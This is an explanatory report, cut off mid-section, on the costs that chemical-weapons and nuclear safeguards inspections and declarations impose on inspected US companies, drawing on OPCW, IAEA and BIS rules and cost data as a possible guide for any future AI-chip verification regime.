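# What treaty verification costs the companies and facility operators that are inspected

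## What do treaty inspections ask of a company, and who pays for which part?

Arms control verification means checking that states keep the promises they made in a treaty. Some of those promises concern materials that private companies handle every day. Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint-pen ink but is also a precursor of mustard gas. Uranium fuels power stations and, at higher enrichment, can be used in a bomb. International inspectors therefore visit privately run plants, and their operators spend money and staff time filing reports, receiving inspectors and occasionally stopping production. No treaty provides for inspecting AI data centers or tracking who holds AI chips. If states ever wrote one, experience with chemical and nuclear inspections would be the closest guide to what it would cost the inspected companies.

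### What the inspectors check

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its member states fund and govern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the destruction of old weapons and inspects ordinary industrial plants. Inspectors compare what they find at a plant with its declaration, a report on relevant chemicals and activities that the operator files through its government. They also look for signs that the plant is making chemical warfare agents.

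How closely inspectors look depends on the chemical. Brock (2000), in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, explained the categories to Congress for its audit office, the General Accounting Office. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no commercial use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, have commercial uses, but industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals have significant commercial uses; phosphorus trichloride, for example, is used to make both insecticides and sarin. Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk, such as acetone, form a separate category. The treaty term for these plants is "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), and the US term for their products is "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals" (UDOCs).

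A routine inspection checks a declaration and does not imply suspicion. A member state can request a challenge inspection at short notice if it suspects another member state of a violation. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* text, the suspected state's government may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. No challenge inspection had taken place by the time Brock testified in September 2000.

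The nuclear system is older, and states founded its inspection body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in 1957. *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay, 2016) describes the agency's work as nuclear safety, nuclear security, help with peaceful uses of the technology, and safeguards. Safeguards are checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept them on all its civilian nuclear material. The nuclear-weapon states accept them by voluntary agreement and only at selected facilities, including some run by American operators.

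The core method is material accountancy. The book inventory is the last physical stocktake plus receipts and production, minus shipments and losses. The gap between that figure and the next stocktake is the "material unaccounted for". Under the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, the template for its agreements with states, the Agency's technical conclusion is a statement of this gap for each accounting area, with a margin of error. Seals and cameras supplement the accounting by showing whether anyone has moved material between measurements.

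States, not companies, sign these treaties, and they then owe the treaty body access to places they often do not own. A CWC member must open the relevant facilities on its territory to inspection, whoever runs them, and must pass laws that bind the people and companies within its jurisdiction. A safeguards agreement likewise covers all civilian nuclear material in the country, in public or private hands. The company's duty therefore comes from national law. In the United States, an operator has four hours after the notice arrives to consent to a chemical inspection. If it does not, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these visits, seeks a warrant.

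### A visit from the plant's side

The American procedure, described in BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, shows roughly what a chemical plant has to do. The OPCW gives the government 120 hours' notice before its team reaches a Schedule 3 or UDOC site and 48 hours' notice before it reaches a Schedule 2 site. For a routine visit to a Schedule 1 facility, it gives 24 hours' notice before the team enters the country. The government aims to notify the plant in writing within six hours. When the inspectors arrive, plant staff brief them for up to three hours on safety, layout, processes and the chemicals on site.

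The team then tours the plant and may interview employees, take photographs and ask for samples. The operator has to produce the records behind its declarations, going back to the start of the previous calendar year, and provide somewhere to read them. Inspectors may not operate equipment themselves, so they ask plant staff to do it when needed. The inspection may last up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or UDOC site and 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site, not counting the opening briefing and closing meeting, unless both sides agree to extend it. Teams usually have two or three inspectors, according to *Chemical Weapons Inspection*, a guide from the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO).

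Some sites also have a facility agreement, which fixes in advance how inspections will run there. The government and the OPCW negotiate it, and the operator may comment on it. Schedule 1 facilities must have one. A Schedule 3 or UDOC site gets one only if its operator asks.

Nuclear inspections reach further into daily operations. IAEA inspectors examine the books, make their own measurements, check the calibration of the plant's instruments, and watch staff take samples and receive duplicates of them. The standard agreement caps routine inspection. A reactor can receive at most one sixth of a person-year of inspection annually. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the cap is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's inventory or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium.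 This cap never falls below one and a half person-years. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could see up to 600 inspector-days a year, and one with 1,600 could see up to 1,200, so smaller plants can face more inspection per effective kilogram. Actual effort may be well below these caps.

### Three payers

According to Brock, three parties split the costs when the first seven US companies went through a CWC inspection. The OPCW paid its inspectors' salaries, travel to the United States and accommodation. The US government paid the salaries and travel of the officials who helped companies prepare and who escorted the inspectors. The companies paid for everything else, which was mostly their own employees' time.

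Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, the host state arranges the inspection team's transport, interpreters, working space, lodging, meals and medical care, and the OPCW reimburses it. As host, the government also supplies the team that receives and escorts the inspectors, which in the United States includes BIS staff. If the operator wants help preparing the plant, an advance team provides it free of charge. Other governments play a similar part. In Britain, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero facilitates every CWC inspection, and DESNZ (2016) lists minimizing disruption to the plant's daily operations among its aims.

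An inspected plant pays no fee for a routine inspection. Member states fund the OPCW through contributions on a scale adapted from the one the United Nations uses. For 2026, the OPCW (2025) approved a budget of €82.9 million, of which about €80 million comes from those contributions. It expects states to reimburse about €248,000, or 0.3% of the total, for inspections connected with chemical weapons and the plants that once made them, but not for industry inspections.

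For nuclear operators the founding text is a document that the IAEA issued in 1972, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, which specialists usually cite by its number, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 15, the state and the Agency each bear the expenses of carrying out their own responsibilities. There are two exceptions. The IAEA reimburses "extraordinary expenses" that the state or anyone under its jurisdiction incurs because of a specific IAEA request, provided the Agency agreed to do so beforehand. It also bears the cost of any additional measuring or sampling that its inspectors request, and here the text contains no condition of prior agreement. (A state that is not an IAEA member gets harsher terms and must repay the Agency's own safeguards expenses in full.)

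In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies these exceptions through its *Expenses* rule, 10 CFR 75.46. Under the rule, the NRC tells licensees which extraordinary expenses the IAEA has agreed to cover and how to document an inspector's request, and helps them get reimbursed.

Both exceptions are narrow. INFCIRC/153 does not list what counts as extraordinary, so an operator that asks for repayment only after spending the money has a weak claim. Staff time spent keeping records, taking inventory and escorting inspectors is an ordinary expense, which the IAEA does not repay. The operator is not a party to the agreement, and national law determines how a government and its operators divide the state's share of the costs. Britain, for example, charges its nuclear operators safeguards fees.

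### Six kinds of cost

"Everything else" covers a good deal, and it helps to break it up.

| Cost type | What the operator pays for | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Keeping records and filing declarations | Every year, with or without an inspection |
| Preparation | Training, legal advice, practice inspections | Before a visit; heaviest the first time |
| Hosting | Staff who brief, escort and answer questions; rooms and copying | At each visit |
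| Interruption | Output lost while production stops or slows | At some visits, and during some equipment work |
| Equipment | Space, access and upkeep for seals, cameras and instruments | Mostly at installation, then upkeep |
| Protection of secrets | Finding sensitive information and keeping it out of view | Before and during each visit |

How much each type matters differs between the two industries. Equipment hardly matters for American chemical plants. The CWC allows monitoring with on-site instruments at Schedule 1 facilities, but BIS does not expect it at the plants it regulates. The IAEA, by contrast, may attach seals and install its own measuring and surveillance devices where its arrangements with the state provide for them. Protecting secrets can be cheap and physical. In Brock's account, one company moved barrels out of the production area, another covered the labels on pipes,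 and some wrote summary sheets so that inspectors would not need the raw production data. Such arrangements are called managed access, which lets inspectors see enough to judge compliance while keeping unrelated secrets out of sight.

Direct cost is what an operator spends on staff, advisers, travel and materials to comply. Interruption cost is the value of the output it loses when production stops or slows. A company can work out its direct costs, at least roughly, from timesheets and invoices. Interruption cost is always an estimate, because it depends on what the plant would otherwise have made and sold, and it can be zero at one plant and large at another. One of Brock's seven companies suspended operations during the inspection for safety reasons and included the lost business in its total, while others kept running. Unless the two kinds of cost are separated, differences between those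 totals reflect which companies shut down more than what inspections require.

Costs can also be divided into one-time and recurring. Writing a first set of procedures or working through a first facility agreement is largely a one-time effort, while declarations are due every year. Preparation for inspections recurs too, but it can shrink with practice. Brock expected that Schedule 1 facilities, which inspectors visit often, might find each visit cheaper as staff got used to it, and that plants with rare visits might not. An operator with a low inspection rate therefore has fewer visits to pay for, but each may cost nearly as much as the first.

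### Why a treaty body's budget does not show what operators spend

Most companies do not publish their compliance costs, and the budgets that treaty bodies publish are not a substitute. The OPCW's 2026 budget, for example, has €33.2 million for verification and provides for 210 industry inspections, or about €158,000 each. That figure overstates what an industry inspection costs the OPCW, because the €33.2 million also pays for verification unrelated to commercial plants. It also cannot be used to estimate what an inspection costs the plant, because it includes none of the plant's own spending.

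The nuclear accounts also leave out operators' costs, such as the wages of a records clerk. Findlay compares what each state contributes to safeguards with what the IAEA spends on applying them in that state. The differences are large and show which governments subsidize others. The United States contributed about €57.9 million in 2013 while costing the Agency practically nothing, and safeguards in Iran cost about €12.1 million more than Iran paid in.

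A lean agency may come with a heavy workload for operators. The IAEA must make full use of each state's own accounting system, which relies on measurements by plant staff, and avoid repeating that system's work. The more measuring the plant does, and the better it does it, the less the Agency has to do.

Some specialists want industry to pay part of the Agency's costs too. Findlay discusses a charge on nuclear electricity, which at 0.015 cents per kilowatt-hour would have raised $360 million worldwide in 2014, though he expected industry and governments to resist it. He also reports a proposal by the safeguards expert Thomas Shea to include the cost of safeguards in the price of new nuclear facilities. Such schemes would make the Agency's expenses visible to operators, but would not make operators' own spending any easier to see.

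The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title requires the annual report to Congress on CWC inspections to list the cost of each inspection to the United States and, separately, the total costs to American firms. To supply the second figure, every inspected facility must send BIS its total inspection-related costs within 90 days. BIS suggests listing the costs of personnel, producing records and shutting down production separately, but requires only the total.

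## What do annual declarations cost chemical firms?

American firms must report their inspection costs to BIS, but not their declaration costs. The available figures are therefore government estimates in "burden hours", the staff time a reporting rule is expected to take. By these estimates, a plant site that makes ordinary organic chemicals spends about five hours a year on its declaration, worth roughly $300. That number is based on very little measurement. The total for the industry depends much more on who has to file than on how long the form is.

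### Who has to file

BIS's *Part 713* lists the American thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals, its *Part 714* lists those for Schedule 3, and its *Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025) lists those for Schedule 1. The UDOC thresholds come from the *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999) of the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called.

| Category | Activity that triggers a declaration | Years that count |
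|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Producing more than 100 grams in total | Last year, next year |
| Schedule 2 | Producing, processing or consuming more than 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of PFIB or amiton, or 1 metric ton of any other Schedule 2 chemical | Last three years, next year |
| Schedule 3 | Producing more than 30 metric tons of any one chemical | Last year, next year |
| UDOCs | Synthesizing more than 200 metric tons in total, or 30 metric tons of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Last year |

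Firms report less detail about less dangerous chemicals. A Schedule 1 producer reports how much it made, consumed and stored, to the nearest gram, and which listed precursors it used. It must also send a technical description of the facility 200 days before production starts. Schedule 2 firms, including those that only process or consume a chemical, report the quantity of each one. Only producers declare Schedule 3 chemicals, and they give a range, such as 200 to 1,000 metric tons. UDOC producers also give a range, and do not have to name the chemicals.

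Anyone who exports or imports a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical above the threshold must also report it, even a trading company that manufactures nothing. They must report Schedule 1 exports and imports in any amount, and BIS (2006) requires notice at least 45 days before most of these shipments.

The three-year look-back for Schedule 2 means a plant must keep filing after it has stopped the activity. In an example from BIS, a site made more than 1 kg of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in 2002 and then dropped below the threshold. It still had to file for 2004, entering "0" for production. The zeros let the OPCW follow trends, but the firm has to check three years of data to know whether it must file.

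BIS also makes firms keep the supporting records for five years from the date the declaration was due. When one company asked in 1999 for three years instead, the Bureau of Export Administration refused because the government has five years to bring an enforcement case. The Bureau estimated storage costs at $52.50 a year per firm, based on a filing cabinet occupying 1.5 square feet of Washington office space. By 2025 BIS had stopped counting this cost because most firms keep the records electronically.

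### How long a filing takes

The Bureau published its figures for hours per filing in *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999): 10.6 for Schedule 1, 11.9 for Schedule 2, 2.5 for Schedule 3 and 5.3 for UDOCs. The figures came from a field test of the forms with nine companies before the program began. Four respondents supplied the UDOC figure, and two supplied the Schedule 3 figure.

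The Bureau extrapolated the Schedule 1 and 2 figures from the 5.3 hours for a four-page UDOC declaration, or 1.325 hours a page. It multiplied this rate by the number of pages in the other forms. Eight pages for Schedule 1 gave 10.6 hours, and the Schedule 2 figure implies nine pages. This assumes that a page takes equally long in each category, which is doubtful because a UDOC producer ticks a range, while a Schedule 2 firm gives separate quantities for each chemical and activity.

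The directly tested figures also look odd, because Schedule 3 declarations require more information than UDOC declarations but supposedly take less than half as long. The difference may be chance, since there were so few respondents. It may also be real, if adding up the output of many unlisted chemicals takes longer than looking up the output of one listed chemical.

BIS still used all four figures in its *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025). It multiplied them by the number of filings it had received and got 3,698 hours a year for declarations and related paperwork. (The statement's total of 15,815 hours also includes inspections, at an assumed 577 hours each.) BIS valued each hour at $56.52, the pay of a federal employee at grade GS-13. At that rate, a Schedule 2 declaration costs about $670, and all 3,698 hours cost about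 $209,000. The Commerce Department spends more than that, about $424,000, to process the declarations.

These cost estimates are probably too low. Employing a chemist costs a company benefits and office space as well as wages, but BIS added nothing for these in 2025, while the 1999 estimate added 20%. The hours also leave out work that doesn't lead to a valid filing. BIS excludes declarations that firms didn't need to submit, and it doesn't count firms that check their output and find it below the threshold.

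Even large errors in BIS's time estimate would not make declarations expensive. If a UDOC declaration took five times as long as BIS assumes, it would cost about $1,500 a year. BIS invited comments on the estimate in 2009 and 2025 and received none. This is only weak evidence that the estimate is right, but firms facing a heavy burden would have had a reason to reply.

The public notice of the estimate, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), lists an annual cost to the public of zero, but that figure apparently excludes staff time.

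### Far fewer filings than forecast

In 1999 the Bureau expected declarations to take 11,656 hours in the first year and cost industry $377,654. Later estimates of the hours are about a third as high. The table compares the forecast with the counts in the 2025 statement and in an earlier BIS *Supporting Statement*, which was based mostly on 2009 filings.

| Type of filing | Hours each | Companies forecast in 1999 | Filings, 2009 count | Filings, 2025 statement |
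|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 10.6 | 36 | 1 | 2 |
| Schedule 2 | 11.9 | 62 | 44 | 64 |
| Schedule 3 | 2.5 | 156 | 129 | 86 |
| UDOC, full | 5.3 | 1,911 | 441 | 363 |
| UDOC, "no changes" | 5.1 | – | 116 | 129 |
| **Total hours, with minor items** | | **11,656** | **3,930** | **3,698** |

The figures in the last column may be older than they appear. BIS had already quoted the same totals in July 2023, in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023), and seems to have reused them.

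The forecast for Schedule 2 was nearly right. Almost all of the error came from UDOCs, which made up 87% of the forecast hours. The 2025 statement has 492 UDOC declarations, about a quarter of the 1,911 companies forecast. The number of companies is probably even further below the forecast, because a company with several plant sites files a declaration for each, and the later counts include amendments.

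The forecast itself is the most likely reason. The Bureau's outreach was "deliberately inclusive", meant to reach every company that might have an obligation. The Bureau then narrowed the list using voluntary survey replies and published industry data. It called the resulting total of some 2,000 firms a "very rough estimate" and described the UDOC group as companies that "may produce" enough to file.

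Exemptions probably also explain some of the gap. The final 1999 rules exempted groups of UDOC producers that the Bureau believed were substantial, though it did not know their size. The Bureau left its forecast of hours unchanged, reasoning that other rule changes would add about 20 filings a year. Twenty filings could not have offset the loss of a substantial group, so the forecast was probably already too high when the Bureau published it.

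A shrinking chemical industry explains much less of the gap. The 2009 count already had only 557 UDOC declarations, and the fall to 492 is small compared with the original gap. Some firms may also fail to file declarations they owe. BIS has had explicit authority since 2006 to ask any company for information about its compliance, but it estimates that it makes about 50 such requests a year, too few to show how common missing declarations are.

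### How definitions set the burden

The treaty fixes the thresholds, but in 1999 it left governments some room to decide what to count toward them. The Bureau showed how much this mattered with PFIB, a toxic by-product of making fluoromonomers, the raw materials for fluorinated plastics. Its threshold is 100 kg. In the Bureau's first example, a site has three plants that handled the following amounts in a year, in kilograms:

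| | Produced | Processed | Consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Plant B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Plant C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole site | 130 | 90 | 90 |

Under an "aggregate" reading, the site's three plants produced 130 kg in total, so the site would have to declare all of them. The Bureau instead required a declaration only if at least one plant exceeded the threshold on its own. None did, so the site did not have to file.

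In a second example, plant D produced 50 kg, processed 50 kg and consumed 50 kg, which makes 150 kg if the three count together. The Bureau applied the threshold to each activity separately, so plant D does not have to file either.

At a third site, plant G produced 110 kg, processed 50 kg and consumed 50 kg, while the two neighboring plants stayed well below the threshold for every activity. This site must file a declaration, but it has to report only the 110 kg that plant G produced.

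For the first site, the narrow reading saves one Schedule 2 declaration, or about 12 hours a year by the official estimate. It also keeps more business information out of the government's files. The treaty text gives the Bureau good support for applying the threshold to each plant separately, since it refers to sites with "one or more plant(s)" above the threshold. The support for counting each activity separately is weaker, because it relies on the word "or" in "produced, processed or consumed". The narrow reading also weakens verification, since a site with ten plants that each made 95 kg of PFIB would not have to declare any of the 950 kg.

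Many products contain a little of a listed chemical, so the Bureau also had to decide when to count the chemicals in mixtures. Its draft rules counted a Schedule 2 chemical once it made up 10% of a mixture, or 30% if the firm was only processing it. Firms found the two limits complicated, and an OPCW survey showed that a single 30% limit was the most common rule elsewhere, so the Bureau adopted that. For Schedule 3, Congress had already set the limit at 80%.

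The 30% rule no longer covers every Schedule 2 chemical. In 2009 the treaty's members agreed on stricter limits for PFIB, amiton and BZ, the more dangerous chemicals listed in Schedule 2A. Under these limits, mixtures with more than 1% of these chemicals can require a declaration if the annual quantity is large enough. In July 2023 BIS lowered the American limit for the three from 30% to 10%, the lowest that US law allows. A plant that makes 130 kg of PFIB in a 12% mixture must now declare it, but the same amount in an 8% mixture still counts as zero.

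The other Schedule 2 chemicals keep the 30% limit, which can determine whether a firm has to file at all. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of pure thiodiglycol, below the 1-metric-ton threshold, and another 300 kg in a mixture. The plant has to file if the mixture is 32% thiodiglycol, because the 300 kg then counts and takes the total over the threshold, but not if the mixture is 25%.

BIS expected the 2023 change to bring few, if any, new filings. Amiton and BZ are defense articles, so firms that make them already keep detailed records under arms-export rules. PFIB arises at plants that already file UDOC declarations. Stricter reporting can therefore cost little when it applies only to firms that already have the data.

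The widest exemptions apply to UDOCs. Some of them came in response to industry's comments on the draft rules. Oil refineries do not declare the products of refining crude oil, and food makers do not declare chemicals in food for people or animals. By-products that go straight into a waste stream are also exempt, which helps pulp and paper mills. Beer and wine are not declared because only chemicals made "by synthesis" count as production, and under the Code of Federal Regulations neither fermentation nor distillation is synthesis. In 2006 BIS clarified that a firm need not declare an unlisted chemical that it uses up in making another chemical that it declares.

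### Why simpler forms save little

BIS has ruled out reusing the reports that chemical firms already file with environmental regulators, which might have saved the firms money. It cited two studies from the early 1990s by the Defense Nuclear Agency and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Environmental rules did not cover all the relevant chemicals, had later deadlines, and applied to manufacturers but not to firms that process or consume chemicals. The last reason matters only for Schedule 2, because only producers declare UDOCs. The other two could still apply to UDOCs, though in 2025 BIS was relying on comparisons more than thirty years old.

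In its earlier statement, BIS noted that companies already keep most if not all of the records they need for environmental, workplace-safety and financial regulators, but not normally in a format that suits a declaration. Most of the work is finding the right figures and converting them.

The "no changes" form saves little time. A UDOC producer whose activities are the same as the year before can send this one-page form instead of the full declaration. BIS assumes that the firm still has to collect the same supporting documents to know that nothing has changed, so it deducts only the typing time, 0.2 hours per form. Across the 129 firms or sites that used the form, this comes to about 26 hours a year, slightly less than exempting five sites from filing would save.

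The savings from electronic filing are harder to judge. In 1999 firms could fill in the forms on a computer and post a floppy disk to BIS, which refused internet filing for fear of exposing business secrets. The 2006 rules set out how to file through a website, and BIS says this has reduced the burden considerably. But its estimates of the hours per declaration have not changed since the field test. If typing takes as little time as BIS assumes for the "no changes" form, filing online cannot have saved much time either.

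American firms may also have less paperwork than their competitors in some other countries. The Bureau wrote in 1999 that some other governments made their firms report far more about their chemical activities, and then decided themselves what to pass on to the OPCW. It gave no hours or costs for those countries. If its description was right, the American figures probably understate what declarations cost there.

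## What does an inspection cost a chemical plant?

A routine inspection costs an American chemical plant roughly $10,000, nearly all of it staff time. That is about thirty times what a typical plant spends on its annual declaration, but about a tenth of what the US government forecast before inspections began. The figures come from companies' reports to BIS, and BIS has not always handled them carefully. They also include little information about lost production, which could cost several times as much as the staff time if a plant had to stop operating.

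### From the notice to the final report

An inspection begins when the State Department, the "National Authority" for the treaty, sends the plant a written notice. The notice names the inspectors and gives the type of inspection, the basis for choosing the site and the starting time. BIS writes separately to ask the plant's contact person whether the plant consents and whether it wants help preparing.

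Under the BIS procedure, an advance team usually reaches the area one or two days after the OPCW gives notice. Schedule 3 and UDOC plants get five days' notice, so they have several days to work with the team. At a Schedule 2 plant, the team may arrive just ahead of the inspectors.

Plants can also ask the Defense Department to help them prepare for possible inspections. Under the U.S. Code, the owner normally repays the department. The National Authority pays instead if the owner is a small business, or if it makes Schedule 3 chemicals or UDOCs and handles no Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals.

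The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* recommends four preparations: checking the declaration, writing a briefing, gathering the records behind the declaration and identifying confidential information. The plant has to do the last of these itself, because the host team treats information as confidential only if the plant has pointed it out.

During the visit, the inspectors, the host team and the plant's own staff move around the site together. In Britain, the OPCW usually sends two to four inspectors, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from UKNA, the British office that implements the treaty. Two officials from DESNZ and a technical adviser from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory escort them. In the United States, BIS leads the host team. Brock found that at the first American inspections, Commerce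 and Defense Department staff escorted the inspectors at all times, and an FBI official was on site for counterintelligence.

Plant employees guide the inspectors and the American host team and answer most of the questions. They are not legally part of the host team, because only federal employees may seek a warrant or negotiate for the United States. The team's leader decides whether an inspector's request to see a particular area or record is reasonable.

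UKNA also asks plants for a lockable room, which the inspectors seal whenever they leave it, and suggests a second room nearby for the escorts. It asks plants to provide lunch too, because inspectors who stay on site finish sooner.

Inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant, since declarations do not describe its manufacturing processes. Plant staff therefore start with a briefing, which may last up to three hours, though UKNA finds that one is usually enough. Both governments advise plants to prepare the briefing well, because a clear one can shorten the rest of the visit.

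The inspectors next take a "windshield tour" of the whole declared site, including any plants that the operator did not have to declare. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, American rules do not require this tour, but it helps the inspectors get their bearings. They then look more closely at feedstock storage, process lines, the outside of reaction vessels, control equipment and waste treatment.

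One aim of inspections at Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and UDOC sites is to confirm that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. BIS lists features that might suggest such production, such as armed guards, guard dogs, blast protection, decontamination equipment and emergency shelters. Ordinary American plants have some of these for safety or security reasons, so staff may have to explain them.

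The records check differs most between categories. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors ask for a material balance covering the three previous years and the current year to date. For a chemical that the plant produces, the opening inventory plus production should equal transfers plus the closing inventory. If a plant starts the year with 12 tons, makes 140 and transfers 145, it should have 7 left. If it has only 6.4 tons, staff must account for the missing 0.6 tons, perhaps as waste or as residue in drums. Inspectors also pick individual batch records to test the summary figures.

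At Schedule 3 and UDOC sites, BIS expects spot checks of production logs, maintenance records or utility reports to be enough, because these plants declare their production only as a range. UKNA tells British Schedule 3 sites to expect a material balance as well, so a plant's workload may depend partly on national practice.

Most of this work is finding and arranging existing records. When the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its record-keeping rules in 2007, it surveyed nine Schedule 2 facilities about the records needed to show that no chemical was unaccounted for. All five that replied already kept those records for their declarations or for internal use.

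Inspections occasionally include sampling too, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. According to UKNA, this usually adds two inspectors to the team. They need about 20 square meters of laboratory space with power and water, and may have to leave their equipment running overnight. Plant staff draw the samples while the inspectors watch. In the United States, the analysis may check only for undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless the parties agree otherwise after consulting the plant.

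An inspection can last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or UDOC site, not counting the briefing and up to 24 hours afterward for reviewing the findings. A visit within these limits can therefore take 123 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 51 hours at a UDOC site. The treaty lets inspectors work around the clock, but UKNA reports that they try to keep to the plant's normal hours. BIS expects a UDOC visit to take two days and a Schedule 2 visit to take four or five.

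Inspectors draft preliminary findings instead of passing or failing the plant. The host team and plant staff check these for errors, and the OPCW issues a final report about two weeks after the inspectors return. BIS gives the plant at least seven working days to comment, then sends a letter listing anything that needs follow-up, such as a corrected declaration. UKNA says small discrepancies, such as an outdated owner's name or a wrong product code, are common. The plant can usually correct them in its next declaration. A British operator can face prosecution if missing records prevent the inspectors from verifying the declaration at all.

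The American plant's last task is to send BIS its cost report.

### What the government forecast and what companies reported

Before inspections began, the Bureau of Export Administration estimated their cost from two mock inspections, one at a Schedule 1 facility and one at a Schedule 2 facility. On average, each took 576 hours of the plant's time and cost it $54,172. The Bureau expected about 40 real inspections a year, at a total annual cost to industry of almost $2.2 million.

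The forecast works out to $94 an hour. For declarations, the Bureau valued an hour of staff time at only $32.40, including overhead. At that rate, 576 hours would cost about $18,700, some $35,500 less than the forecast. Outside lawyers, travel or more expensive staff might account for the difference, but the Bureau did not publish a breakdown.

Actual costs turned out much lower. The first evidence came from the seven companies that Brock's office questioned in 2000. Later averages come from the companies' mandatory reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the average for fiscal 2009, and the Department of Commerce published those for fiscal 2012, 2015 and 2018 in statements from 2013, 2016 and 2019. The 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* contains the latest figure.

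The table converts these figures to 2025 dollars using the federal GS-13 hourly wage in each statement, since most of the cost is staff time. That wage rose from $27 in 1999 to $56.52 in 2025, so each 1999 dollar becomes $2.09. The table also uses the 1999 wage for 2000. Using a consumer-price index instead would change the numbers somewhat but not the pattern.

| Figures for | Inspections | Plant's cost | In 2025 dollars | Government's hosting cost | In 2025 dollars |
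|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 forecast | 2 mock | $54,172 | $113,400 | $110,240 | $230,800 |
| First companies, 2000 | 7 | $6,000–$107,000 | $12,600–$224,000 | – | – |
| Fiscal 2009 | 21 | $9,743 | $14,300 | $24,118 | $35,400 |
| Fiscal 2012 | 19 | $8,514 | $11,300 | $20,625 | $27,300 |
| Fiscal 2015 | 14 | $7,218 | $9,400 | $15,686 | $20,400 |
| Fiscal 2018 | 21 | $7,017 | $8,300 | $18,343 | $21,800 |
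| 2025 statement | 21 | $11,928 | $11,900 | $24,731 | $24,700 |

Adjusted for wages, the forecast was 8 to 14 times too high, probably in part because of the mix of plants. The Bureau tested the two categories with the strictest inspections and applied the average to all 40 expected visits, although many would be to UDOC plants and last about two days. The later averages cover Schedule 2 and UDOC sites, plus some Schedule 3 sites in most years. BIS does not publish separate averages for each category, so the effect of the mix is impossible to measure.

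The rarity of facility agreements is another likely reason. The forecast included time spent supplying information for a draft agreement, but by 2025 only two American facilities had requested and received one. Plants and officials may also have become quicker with practice, as the Bureau predicted in 1999.

The government's hosting bill fell along with the plants' costs. It covers the host team's pay, travel and equipment, the testing of the inspectors' equipment, and the FBI's support. By fiscal 2012 BIS had reduced the size of its host teams, which it said lowered the cost. In the forecast and in every later set of figures, the government spends between 2 and 2.6 times as much on hosting an inspection as the plant spends on being inspected.

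### Why the first seven companies' totals differed so much

The most expensive of the first seven inspections cost the company nearly 18 times as much as the cheapest. Brock's office could not audit the figures, but it asked the companies how they had calculated them and found that some of the spread came from differences in bookkeeping.

Companies had counted different things. One included all its work to comply with the CWC regulations, even its initial declaration, as well as the cost of briefing headquarters executives on the results. Another included a practice inspection it held before receiving notice. Others counted only the period from the notice until the inspectors left. Two reported only labor and travel, while others added conference rooms, photocopiers, faxes and delivery services.

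The companies also valued staff time differently. Some multiplied hours by each employee's actual wage, and others used a standard rate. Most added employee benefits, but one did not. Two companies set up a cost code so that staff could charge their time to the inspection as they worked. Another thought a separate code would be a waste of money for such a rare event.

Other differences reflected real spending. A plant that handles several relevant chemicals has more to prepare than a plant that handles one. Two companies hired outside lawyers, while others used their own. One trained the employees who might meet the inspectors. Brock did not link these choices to particular totals, so it is unclear whether the company that reported $107,000 was the one that stopped production and counted the lost business.

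The sample was also unrepresentative because inspections had begun only in May 2000, and every site visited by September used or made Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. Brock expected Schedule 3 and UDOC inspections to cost less because they are limited to 24 hours. The later averages, which include UDOC plants, are consistent with that.

BIS has since given companies somewhat clearer instructions. Its handbook lists what to include: the time of staff who take part, administrative and legal costs, any effect on production and anything else directly related to the inspection. It does not specify how to value an hour of staff time or whether to count a rehearsal. The President's annual report to Congress has to give only the total for all firms. Neither that total nor the averages BIS publishes shows any remaining variation among firms.

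### How reliable are the averages?

The statements measure the burden of an inspection in two incompatible ways, as an average cost in dollars and as 577 hours. BIS multiplies the hours by the number of inspections to get the total burden on industry. For 21 inspections, that comes to 12,117 hours, the total in both the fiscal 2009 and the 2025 figures.

BIS's 2025 statement gives two sources for the 577 hours. The main text attributes the figure to actual hours reported by industry, while a footnote attributes it to mock inspections at a Schedule 1 and a Schedule 2 facility. The footnote is almost certainly right, because 577 is the 1999 forecast of 576.33 rounded up. BIS was already using that forecast in 2007, when it assigned 6,340 hours to 11 inspections. The figure has stayed the same in every statement since, although an average of companies' yearly reports would have changed.

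The dollar averages imply far fewer hours. Dividing each average by the hourly rate in its own statement gives about 211 hours for both 2025 and fiscal 2009. The two results aren't directly comparable, because BIS added 20% to the wage for overhead in the earlier statement but not in the later one. The last column below uses the wage without overhead throughout.

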